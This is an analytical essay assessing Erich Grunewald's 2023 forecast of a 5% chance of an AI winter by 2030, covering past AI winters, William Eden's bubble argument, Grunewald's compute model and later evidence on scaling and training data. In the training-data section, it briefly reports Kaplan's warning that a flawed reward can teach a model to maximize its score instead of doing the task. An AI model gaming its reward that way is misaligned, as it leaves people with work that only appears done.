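# Erich Grunewald's "The Prospect of an AI Winter": a 5% forecast and how it has fared

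## The two past AI winters and William Eden's case for a third

*The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023) is an essay by Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance. He posted it on 27 March 2023 on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where many readers worry about risks from AI. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Grunewald put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter for the forecast as a drawdown (the percentage fall from an earlier peak to a later low) of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. He was answering William Eden, an investor who had argued on Twitter a month earlier that a winter was coming.

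Both men could draw on the history of two earlier AI winters, usually dated to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, as in the EA Forum's *AI winter* entry. Each time, researchers had promised a great deal, sponsors had funded the work, and the systems fell short. The second winter is well documented, but the first is more open to doubt than the precise dates suggest.

### The 1970s

AI became a field in the mid-1950s, and its founders expected rapid progress. Herbert Simon, one of the most eminent, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected people to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Hopes were even higher for perceptrons, which are simple networks of artificial neurons that learn from examples. Frank Rosenblatt developed the first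 ones with money from the US Navy, and the New York Times reported expectations that such a machine would one day walk, talk, see, write and reproduce itself.

Machine translation was the first of these hopes to fail. American agencies had been paying for it since the 1950s, mainly because they wanted to read Russian. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel with the Defense Department and the CIA among its sponsors, reviewed the results and found very little of use, and the agencies largely stopped funding it. Three years later Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of perceptrons that helped to end mainstream work on them. Networks with several layers of neurons would not have had those limits, but nobody yet knew how to train them.

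In Britain, the setback came in 1973 with the *Lighthill Report*. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university research, had asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's view of the field. After two months of reading and correspondence, Lighthill (1973) singled out the "combinatorial explosion" as a general cause of disappointment. A program that reasons from stored facts has to consider ways of combining them, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of facts. Ten facts form about a thousand subsets and twenty form about a million, so a faster computer helps very little. Lighthill thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". He found real success only where programmers had supplied detailed human knowledge of one narrow subject, as in a program that worked out the structure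 of chemical compounds.

John McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. His point made little difference in Britain, where the academic establishment, including the council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

In the United States, most of the money came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Through the 1960s, it funded a few laboratories, chiefly at MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or a demand for particular results. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Congress ended this with the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which limited the department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. Lighthill's doubts then led the department to convene its own panel, and DARPA moved money out of robotics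 and towards projects with a defined mission.

It is less clear how far total funding fell. The National Research Council found that DARPA's payments to its three main universities hardly diminished as the scrutiny began, though demands for reports and tangible results grew. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He found that membership of SIGART, the AI interest group within the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 when Lighthill's report came out to 3,500 by mid-1978, after what were supposedly the worst years. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and Haigh allows that the famous laboratories may have suffered while the field around them grew. Still, anyone who argues from precedent seems to have one clear winter and one doubtful one.

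### The late 1980s

The clear case of an AI winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying a list of written rules. Engineers interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, and corrected any rules that led to mistakes on test cases. Haigh's main example in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, is XCON, a program that converted customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into instructions for the factory. Its first version held 480 rules. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

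Startups rushed in. Some sold software for writing rules, and others sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. Governments followed because they feared Japan, which had begun a large national computing project. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program and committed $1 billion over ten years, with a self-driving vehicle for the Army among the goals. According to the National Research Council, federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

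By 1984, older AI researchers already felt "deep unease" about inflated expectations, which a panel discussed at the field's annual American conference that year. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the military vehicles failed to drive, Japan gave up, every startup went under, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He thought this unlikely, but noted that some people already called it the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

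By the end of the decade much of it was happening. Expert systems turned out to be what McCarthy called brittle, in that a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete. They also needed constant upkeep, so programs meant to replace scarce experts created a need for new ones. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems, which few other companies could afford. The market for Lisp machines collapsed once Sun Microsystems and others sold cheaper general-purpose workstations that did the job. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and its leaders then shifted its computing research to number-crunching for problems such as weather prediction.

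The dates are again a little misleading. Federal spending on AI was still rising slowly in 1988, a year after the winter's conventional start, so the commercial market seems to have declined before government budgets did. Haigh describes a two-decade slump that lasted well past 1993. By 2010, mentions of AI in a large body of English text were less than a third as common as at the peak.

Haigh also compares expert systems with relational databases, which store data in linked tables. Both reached the market at about the same time, as bold ideas of disputed practicality, through startups with close ties to universities. Relational databases became standard in business, and Oracle grew rich on them. Expectations were high for both technologies, but ordinary companies could not use expert systems, unlike relational databases, without a resident team of specialists. Grunewald, too, blames the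 winters chiefly on AI's failure to produce impressive results.

### The terms of the 2023 argument

By 2023 the dominant systems learned from data instead of following rules that people had written. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a neural network with many layers trained on an enormous quantity of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the text well. Developers had found that they could improve models by using more computing power, data and parameters, an approach they call scaling.

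They measure computing in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and compare amounts in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The largest models at the time had taken roughly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Better methods can also reach the same performance with less computing, which is called algorithmic progress.

Eden wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Grunewald preferred the term transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, because he thought it was more useful for discussing investment and profit.

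### Eden's thread

On 28 February 2023, Eden published a thread of 66 posts explaining why he was not worried about the dangers of advanced AI. A major reason was that he did not expect AI to become that advanced. He saw "a classic bubble scenario", based on trends that he thought could not continue.

One of those trends was in hardware. For decades, computing had become steadily cheaper as the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Eden thought Moore's law was "looking weaker and weaker" and that the price of computing was no longer falling exponentially. He concluded that the computing available in the world would most likely grow by at most another factor of 100, which would probably not be enough for AGI without some new architecture.

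One commenter on Grunewald's essay estimated that spending on training runs grows about tenfold every two years. At that pace, scaling would use up Eden's hundredfold increase in four years if computing gets no cheaper. But Eden's ceiling applies to the world's total, and any one training run uses only part of it. The largest runs could therefore grow faster than the total for a while, which would postpone the limit without removing it.

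Even this much growth depended on a steady supply of chips. Their supply chain runs through a small number of firms and places, above all Taiwan, and Eden gave a war between the United States and China over the island as an example of what could break it. Unlike the argument about Moore's law, this one depends on a political event rather than a trend. Such an event could bring on a winter even if everything else about AI was going well.

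Eden argued that unreliability limited the economic value of existing systems. Engineers measure reliability in "nines". A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each further nine means removing nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and Eden held that the third and fourth are far harder to reach than the first and second. He described the parts of the economy that could tolerate answers that are 99% correct as "ones that don't create/capture most of the value".

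Eden's case is supported by the way errors compound over long tasks. Suppose that a job has 100 steps, that a system gets each one right 99% of the time, and that one uncorrected error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the whole job succeeds about 37% of the time. The success rate rises to about 90% if each step is 99.9% reliable, and to 99% if each is 99.99% reliable. Errors matter less when someone can easily check the work and fix them, so the strength of the argument depends on how much valuable work can be checked this way.

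Eden's main example was self-driving cars, which had been about to arrive for over a decade. He called keeping a car between cones in an open desert a toy problem compared with driving through a busy city, where the car has to guess other people's intentions. He also said the new systems were inscrutable. Engineers could at least read the rules of an expert system, but when one of the new systems makes a mistake, nobody can trace the reasoning that led to it, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

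On this view, the only work left for AI was low in cost, risk and importance, and Eden did not think there was enough money in it to meet investors' expectations. He ruled out web search, a huge market in which an occasional wrong answer does little harm, because of inference cost, the cost of running a trained model to answer a request. The hosts of the *All-In* podcast had estimated that a ChatGPT query cost about 10 times as much as a Google search, while analysts Eden had consulted calculated more carefully and put it at 3 to 5 times. Search engines earn only a little on each query, and Eden wrote that an improvement of something like 10% is already a "killer app" in that business, so a product that cost several times as much was "not in the running".

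Eden's points are stronger together. Scaling needs ever larger sums from investors, who want a return within a reasonable time. The large returns are in work that demands high reliability, which the systems of 2023 lacked. More computing might make them reliable enough, but computing was running into its own limits, and the easier markets either paid too little or cost too much to serve. Eden therefore made a testable prediction that within a few years investors would lose money and spend less on computing. Since scaling was the main source of progress, this would also slow the improvement that might have brought investors back.

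Eden called profitability the single key to the question, so much faster chip progress than he expected would not by itself refute his forecast. A winter could still arrive if AI products lost money. If the products made good profits, investors would have little reason to leave, whatever happened to Moore's law. Eden gave no probability and acknowledged that he could be very wrong.

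## Grunewald's reply: a 5% chance by 2030

Eden had given no probability. In *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Grunewald put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%. He claimed little precision for this number, giving it "with all the robustness that having written a blog post inspires". He would not count fading interest as a winter unless funding fell too.

He also disclosed that he would "pretty much be out of a job" in a winter, because there would be little AI to govern. He would still have welcomed one, because he thought humanity "completely unprepared" for TAI and considered a winter far better than some of the alternatives. He believed he would have held the same view when he was a programmer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) now lists him as a senior researcher working on AI chip export controls and data centre security.

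### What would cause a winter

Grunewald blamed the earlier winters on poor results. He thought AI that worked well would have attracted substantial investment even in a recession and after academic funding dried up. But adequate machine translation did not arrive until the mid-2010s, and the neural networks of the 1980s learned slowly and made many mistakes. Hardware was part of the problem, as he estimated that Lisp machines delivered 6 to 7 orders of magnitude less computing per dollar than modern chips.

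The late 1980s fit this reading well, but the 1970s fit it less well because the Mansfield Amendment restricted all of the Defense Department's basic research, regardless of AI's results. Still, Grunewald based the rest of his essay on a premise he drew from this history, that by far the most likely cause of a winter is AI systems no longer becoming more useful, and therefore more profitable. Eden, who called profitability the key to the question, could have accepted this. The two men disagreed about whether the systems would keep improving and become profitable.

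If a winter did come within a decade, Grunewald expected one of three causes. The first was that scaling would stop producing large improvements. For example, OpenAI might train GPT-5 with far more computing power, data and parameters than GPT-4 and find the result unimpressive. He saw no sign of this in March 2023.

The second was that out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning good performance on problems unlike those in the training data, would remain far off. Grunewald contrasted composing new pieces in the Romantic style, which is a familiar kind of problem, with developing a new kind of music, as Beethoven, Schubert and Berlioz did. He found it hard to tell how far AI systems could already generalise in this way, partly because the line between familiar and unfamiliar problems is blurry. He also thought investment might well continue despite such a limit, since a lot of economically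 useful work involves familiar problems.

The third was a shortage of good training data. He was less sure about this one, but expected engineers to find ways around it.

Grunewald treated regulation, spectacular accidents, war between great powers and severe recession as secondary possibilities. Eden had given more weight to war because it would threaten Taiwan's chip factories. When a reader asked Grunewald what kind of conflict he had in mind, he suggested that the United States and China might destroy each other's chip factories, which would make investment in AI companies less profitable. But he wondered whether even this might raise investment, as both countries rushed to rebuild.

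### The computing model

Grunewald was less pessimistic than Eden about chip progress, though he said he was no expert on semiconductors. He pointed out that the speed of a single processor core fell below its earlier trend around 2005, and that manufacturers kept adding transistors by putting more cores on each chip. They might likewise get past the limits of shrinking transistors by stacking components vertically, packaging chips more tightly or using new materials.

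But his main question was how much computing power a developer could afford to put into one AI system. That also depends on the developer's budget and on how efficiently its methods use the computing power, so he built a simple model of when someone could train a TAI.

Grunewald's model includes an estimate of how much computing would be enough to train TAI. He based it on Daniel Kokotajlo's thought experiment *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude), which asked readers what people could build if everyone in AI suddenly had a trillion times more computing, along with the memory and bandwidth to use it. OpenAI, which had trained GPT-3 with about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, could then train something with 10<sup>35</sup>. Grunewald found the possibilities dizzying and judged that something between 10<sup>34</sup> and 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP could be enough for TAI. He settled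 on 10<sup>35</sup>, about 11 orders of magnitude above the largest models of the time, though this figure is a judgement rather than a measurement.

The target is in FLOP at 2022 efficiency, so better methods count towards it. If a future developer's methods need only a thousandth of the computing that 2022 methods needed, a run of 10<sup>32</sup> actual operations is worth 10<sup>35</sup>. The model multiplies three quantities:

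effective computing = money spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of methods

Grunewald gave each quantity a range for its rate of growth.

**Operations per dollar.** Grunewald assumed that the performance a dollar buys would double every 1.5 to 3.1 years until 2030 and grow half as fast afterwards. The range comes from Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Developers train most large models on this type of chip. For the 26 processors that researchers commonly used in machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 3.1. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu thought 2.5 years was more accurate, because the faster trend probably came partly from laboratories choosing better chips over time.

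**Efficiency of methods.** Grunewald started from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). Its central estimate was that better methods halve the computing needed to classify images in ImageNet, a standard test collection, every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. He assumed that each halving would take 50% longer for transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, which gives a range of 6 to 37.5 months. He had one piece of evidence that text models might progress even more slowly. He estimated that MosaicBERT, a language model from 2023, took slightly more computing to train than the similarly capable BERT-Base had in 2018, although it cost less.

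Grunewald assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every 6 to 10 months until it reached $10 billion. This rate matches Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which covers 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. To defend the ceiling, he argued that a company that had already spent $1 billion on a model and seen it do amazing things would consider spending $10 billion on transformative AI obviously profitable, since companies spend 10 to 100 times as much on some mergers.

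Grunewald got a 50% chance of TAI by 2040 and an 80% chance by 2045 from these assumptions. He compared this with a much more detailed 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gave a median of about 2050. Cotra had since moved her best guess to about 2040.

### A rough check

A reader can check the 2040 figure by taking the midpoint of each range and adding up the growth over the 17 years from early 2023 to early 2040. Each doubling adds about 0.3 orders of magnitude. The starting budget is $3.27 million, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run in its study. This illustrative calculation does not reconstruct Grunewald's own.

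| Input | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude gained by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 2.3 years, then 4.6 years after 2030 | 1.6 |
| Money spent | 8 months, up to $10 billion | 3.5 |
| Efficiency of methods, midpoint of the range | about 22 months | 2.8 |
| Efficiency of methods, from the 9-month central estimate | 13.5 months | 4.5 |

With the midpoint for methods, the total is 7.9 orders of magnitude, well short of 11, and the model doesn't reach its target until around 2053. The 9-month estimate is fairer because the range is lopsided. It raises the total to 9.6 and moves the date up to about 2044, but neither version reproduces 2040. Starting from GPT-4, which OpenAI released two weeks before the essay, doesn't help because its larger training run had already used up part of the growth in spending.

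Part of the gap probably comes from Grunewald's use of whole ranges. Fast progress compounds over 17 years, so the fast end of a range can bring the date forward a lot. The date also depends on the target, and if 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP were enough, the second version would reach it by about 2041. His 2040 date therefore looks somewhat, but not wildly, optimistic on his own inputs.

The table also shows how little of the result depends on chips. They contribute 1.6 orders of magnitude by 2040, less than the two that Eden allowed for growth in the world's computing. Grunewald could have conceded much of Eden's argument about Moore's law and kept most of his model, because money and better methods contribute most of the total.

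So far, the two inputs that are easiest to observe have stayed within Grunewald's ranges. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025, towards the fast end of his range. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then rose rapidly as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On spending, Epoch AI estimates that the computing for GPT-4 cost $40 million and that for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $500 million. That is a doubling roughly every eight months, in the middle of his range, and spending could still grow 20-fold before reaching his ceiling.

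### The 2029 result

Grunewald also ran the model with a much lower target. Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, had asked how large the largest training run would be before the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%. Its users' range was 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP. When Grunewald used this range as a 90% interval for the target, the median date for TAI fell to 2029, which he called "terrifying".

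The illustration comes closer to his result here. The middle of that range is 6.5 orders of magnitude above the models of 2023, and with the 9-month estimate the illustration reaches it in late 2030. Effective computing grows by about 0.85 orders of magnitude a year until spending reaches the $10 billion ceiling. Once spending hits the ceiling and chip progress slows, growth falls to about 0.33 orders of magnitude a year. Targets that can be reached before the ceiling therefore arrive very soon, while each further order of magnitude takes about three years.

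This makes the early date sensitive to how fast spending grows. Epoch AI's training-cost study found that the cost of the largest systems had risen by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year since 2015, less than half the rate for all systems. At that pace, spending would still approach $10 billion by 2040, so the later date would barely change. But by 2029 spending would have grown by little more than one order of magnitude, compared with nearly three at Grunewald's rate.

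The target is also weak evidence. The question had opened only two months before the essay, and by March 2025 Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* (2023) had just seven forecasters, with a median of 1.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. By mid-2026, with eight forecasters, Metaculus showed 5.5 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and its upper figure had risen to about 10<sup>39</sup>. The range Metaculus shows covers only the middle half of the community's prediction. If the same was true in 2023, Grunewald was wrong to treat it as a 90% interval, and the spread of dates should have been much wider.

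### Barnett on algorithmic progress

Matthew Barnett commented the day after the essay appeared that readers should not take the trend in algorithmic progress "too literally". He said researchers knew the rate only for computer vision, where the estimate was very uncertain, and did not understand what caused the progress. Barnett thought it plausible that the progress came from a growing number of experiments, in which case it could slow once the field ran short of talented researchers or hardware to run them.

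Barnett added that fast algorithmic progress is often what makes such models predict TAI soon. This holds for Grunewald's model. If every other input stays at its midpoint, the fast end of the range for algorithmic progress gives a date of about 2034 and the slow end gives about 2067, so one poorly measured input can move the date by more than three decades. Grunewald did list a change in the pace of algorithmic progress among the ways his model might fail, but 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2045 is a narrow spread for a model with such an uncertain input.

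Barnett also objected to treating the rate as a fact of nature, because this suggests that people can do little to change it. If progress depends on experiments, it depends partly on the money that pays for them. A fall in investment would then slow progress on methods as well as training runs, an effect the model leaves out.

A year later, evidence on the rate of algorithmic progress was still thin. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) noted that few works had investigated it in machine learning. The paper summarized Erdil and Besiroglu's results as attributing 25% to 70% of the gains in image classification to better algorithms.

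### aogara on money and data

A commenter called aogara made a more direct case for a winter, based on two trends that would probably end within the decade. One was the growth in spending on training runs. If the cost of a run kept growing tenfold every two years, it would reach $100 billion by 2032, three times Google's research and development budget. Unless TAI arrived first, spending growth would have to slow, and progress would probably slow too.

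The other was data. aogara wrote that high-quality text would run out well before 2030, possibly within a year or two. Another reader, Nick Laing, asked whether peer-reviewed journals could fill the gap. aogara calculated that the academic collections in the Pile, a large public set of training text, held about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If these were a tenth of the academic literature, all of it would come to about 400 billion tokens. That would add only about a quarter to the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla, a leading model from 2022. aogara saw more promise in training on images as well as text.

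Grunewald's model already accounts for most of the point about money. It caps spending at a tenth of aogara's $100 billion, and at the midpoint rate spending reaches that cap in late 2030. After that, the number of actual operations in the largest run grows about a ninth as fast. However, the model has no limit on data, so a data shortage would make its dates too early. Grunewald acknowledged this as another way the model could be wrong.

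In February 2024 aogara reconsidered the earlier claim that spending "can't continue scaling like this", writing "Or can it?" and linking to a Wall Street Journal report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was seeking trillions of dollars for chips. A plan to raise money is weak evidence that investors will provide it, but the growth in training costs up to 2025 also suggests that they will.

*Slowdown After 2028* also makes this argument, with later dates. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, about when natural text runs out. Matching the progress of the roughly six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years, unless new ways of training models to reason give them abilities they don't already have.

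Slower growth alone is not a winter under Grunewald's definition, which requires a 50% drawdown in investment. If developers spent $10 billion on their largest training run every year, progress might disappoint, but investment would not have fallen. For aogara's slowdown to become a winter, investors would also have to conclude that the existing systems will not earn enough.

### Where the 5% comes from

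The computing model estimates when TAI will arrive, mostly giving dates well after 2030, and is not the source of the 5%. Grunewald did not think a winter depended on that date. As he understood it, investors mostly wanted a return within ten years from ordinary products, so a long wait for TAI need not drive them away. A winter in the late 2020s could also be followed by TAI in 2040. MaxRa, another commenter, suggested that if TAI arrived in, say, 2027, the next two years might be strange enough for AI funding to fall by half for reasons unrelated to disappointment.

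The model also assumes much of what Eden disputed. In it, spending on training runs keeps doubling until it reaches $10 billion, which is the growth a winter would interrupt. Spending accounts for more than half of the model's growth in effective computing before 2030. Grunewald argued that the money would continue because more powerful systems create stronger incentives to fund the next ones. That is plausible, but it is an argument about investors, and the calculation provides no further evidence for it.

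The model weakens one of Eden's reasons for expecting a winter. If developers can increase effective computing by several orders of magnitude even as chip progress slows, hardware alone is unlikely to stop AI from improving before 2030. The chance of a winter should be lower than Eden's argument implies, though the model cannot quantify the difference.

The record of past AI winters alone suggests a chance higher than 5%. Two winters began in the roughly 67 years between the field's founding and the essay. If winters arrived at random at that rate, the chance of a new one in any seven-year period would be about 19%, or about 10% if only the well-documented winter of the late 1980s is counted. One or two events are a poor basis for a rate, and it is unclear whether either winter halved total investment. But the comparison shows how much Grunewald's forecast relied on his view that the AI of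 2023 differed from its predecessors because it already produced impressive results and had many more users. He does not seem to have published a revised forecast since.

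## Whether AI systems kept improving

Grunewald thought a winter would come mainly if AI stopped getting more useful, so his forecast depends on a few technical questions that he and Eden answered differently. By December 2026 most of these questions had fairly clear answers, with reliability the main exception.

### Scaling

Grunewald said that a much larger GPT-5 that failed to impress would be a warning sign for scaling. For about a year, this seemed to be happening. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and other outlets soon wrote that scaling had hit a wall. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6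 Sonnet and had seen this as "a big disaster".

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to a cool reception. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford gathered early verdicts from testers with good records in their own fields. The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no real improvement in mathematics, and the forecaster Jesse Richardson did not find it good at forecasting elections. The consensus was that GPT-5 was an incremental improvement.

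But GPT-5 was not the experiment Grunewald had described. OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation, and on that trend GPT-5 would have used about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

The reason is how developers divide computing between two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, it learns to do tasks, increasingly through reinforcement learning, where it attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until 2024 most developers used about 100 times more computing for pretraining than for post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimated that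 these methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. A developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI might have done better still by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thought the company lacked the time, data and computing for the necessary experiments.

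GPT-4.5 is the closer match to Grunewald's warning sign, since it was a much larger model that disappointed people, but it was still better than its predecessors. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and the earlier GPT-4o scored 127, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 149 with weaker pretraining. Scaling pretraining still worked, but for a while spending the money on reasoning worked better.

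In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The figures show why people had talked of a wall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-5.2's loss was little different from that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models had come from post-training. Pretraining then began to improve again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

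The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data. Anthropic's curve bends less, with a pause and then a recovery but no sudden acceleration like OpenAI's. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists a loss of 0.279 for three successive Claude models between June 2024 and February 2025, 0.250 for a model from April 2026, and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by early December.

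The overall ability of AI systems kept rising. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the index in November 2025. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was 20 points higher about a year later, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

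The size of the acceleration is debatable. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so a claim that progress doubled in speed depends partly on the scale. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist noticed that progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and in Anthropic's only in late 2025, each once and by a factor of about two. This would fit each company making a single switch to reasoning models at a different time. Grunewald's forecast required only that AI keep improving, so these objections about speed do not count against it.

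### What Kaplan's figures do to the computing argument

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that recent growth in what models can do had come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as for training runs.

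The word "most" allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the opening post noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest Claude models may well have exceeded it. The count could also miss some computing. Epoch AI had observed a year earlier that a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and that it is unclear whether the large model's training should count towards the small one's total.

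Still, the figure is remarkably low. On the old trend, computing grew a hundredfold per generation. If that trend would have put GPT-5 at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, GPT-4 took about 10<sup>25</sup>, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times as much computing as GPT-4, or less than half a generation's growth. Anyone who forecast ability from computing alone would have expected a modest improvement on GPT-4.

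Eden had allowed for at most another hundredfold growth in the world's computing. He was probably too pessimistic about the amount. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Together these rates give about a 60-fold increase by mid-2026, and the increase would pass a hundredfold early in 2027. But Eden meant all available computing, including older and more ordinary chips, and that total has probably grown more slowly.

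Eden's larger mistake was to treat this quantity as the limit on progress. Most of the Claude models of 2026 differ from GPT-4 by less than one of his two orders of magnitude. He did write that scaling looked "played out" without a major change, such as a new architecture or paradigm, but he did not expect that change within two years. Training models to reason through reinforcement learning is arguably such a change, so his premise may have been right about the methods of 2023.

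Grunewald's model holds up better because it included improvements in methods as well as growth in computing. The midpoints of his ranges for spending and chips imply that the largest training run would use about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the end of 2026, so most Claude models needed no more raw computing than he projected. His range for methods now looks too slow, since even at its fast end the computing needed for a given result halved only every six months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that between 2023 and 2025 the computing needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, or halved every two to three months. But matching an existing level is probably easier than going beyond it.

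Separating methods from computing is also harder than Grunewald's model assumes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual improvements and attributed 91% of the total efficiency gain at 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to two of them, the move to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both save far more computing in large training runs than in small ones. If that is typical, a developer with little computing gains little from better methods, and Grunewald's three quantities cannot simply be multiplied together. Barnett was therefore right to warn that the rate of algorithmic progress was poorly understood, although progress so far has been faster than expected.

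### Training data

Data was the resource expected to run short first. Grunewald cited a 2022 forecast by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI that developers would use up high-quality text around 2024. Developers still had enough text that year. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as were used for Chinchilla. Villalobos and colleagues moved their estimate that same year to between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 the most likely year. They had learned that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books and other curated text, and that a model can usefully train on the same text several times.

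Grunewald expected engineers to find ways around a shortage of training data, and he calculated whether paying people to write could be one of them. If OpenAI spent $200,000 a month, roughly the salaries of ten well-paid engineers, it could hire about 88 writers at $10 to $15 an hour. If each wrote 500 to 1,500 words an hour for nine hours a day, they would produce about 173 million words a year. Chinchilla's training set held about 1.05 trillion words, so doubling it would take about 6,000 years. To do it in one year, OpenAI would need over half a million writers and about $15 billion.

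He thought synthetic data (text that AI systems generate) was a more likely solution. His example was Alpaca, a small model fine-tuned on text from GPT-3. Developers did use synthetic data, but reinforcement learning changed the problem more. A model that practises on mathematics or programming needs problems and a way to check its answers, but it produces the worked solutions itself. Human writing still supplies most of models' general knowledge, but progress no longer depends on finding more of it.

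A shortage of practice environments for reinforcement learning may replace the expected shortage of text. Epoch AI listed the supply of these environments among the possible limits on further scaling. Anthropic runs thousands of them, and Kaplan warned, according to 机器之心, that a single flaw in how one of them rewards a model can teach it to maximize its score instead of doing the task. Good environments therefore take skilled work to build. The difficulty of building them has not stopped progress so far, and the revised date for running out of text is still two years away.

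### New kinds of problem

Grunewald's other possible cause of a winter was that AI systems might lack true out-of-distribution generalisation, by which he meant finding ideas "obviously drawn from outside familiar distributions". Research mathematics is a good test of this, because experts can check whether a proof is correct and whether it is new.

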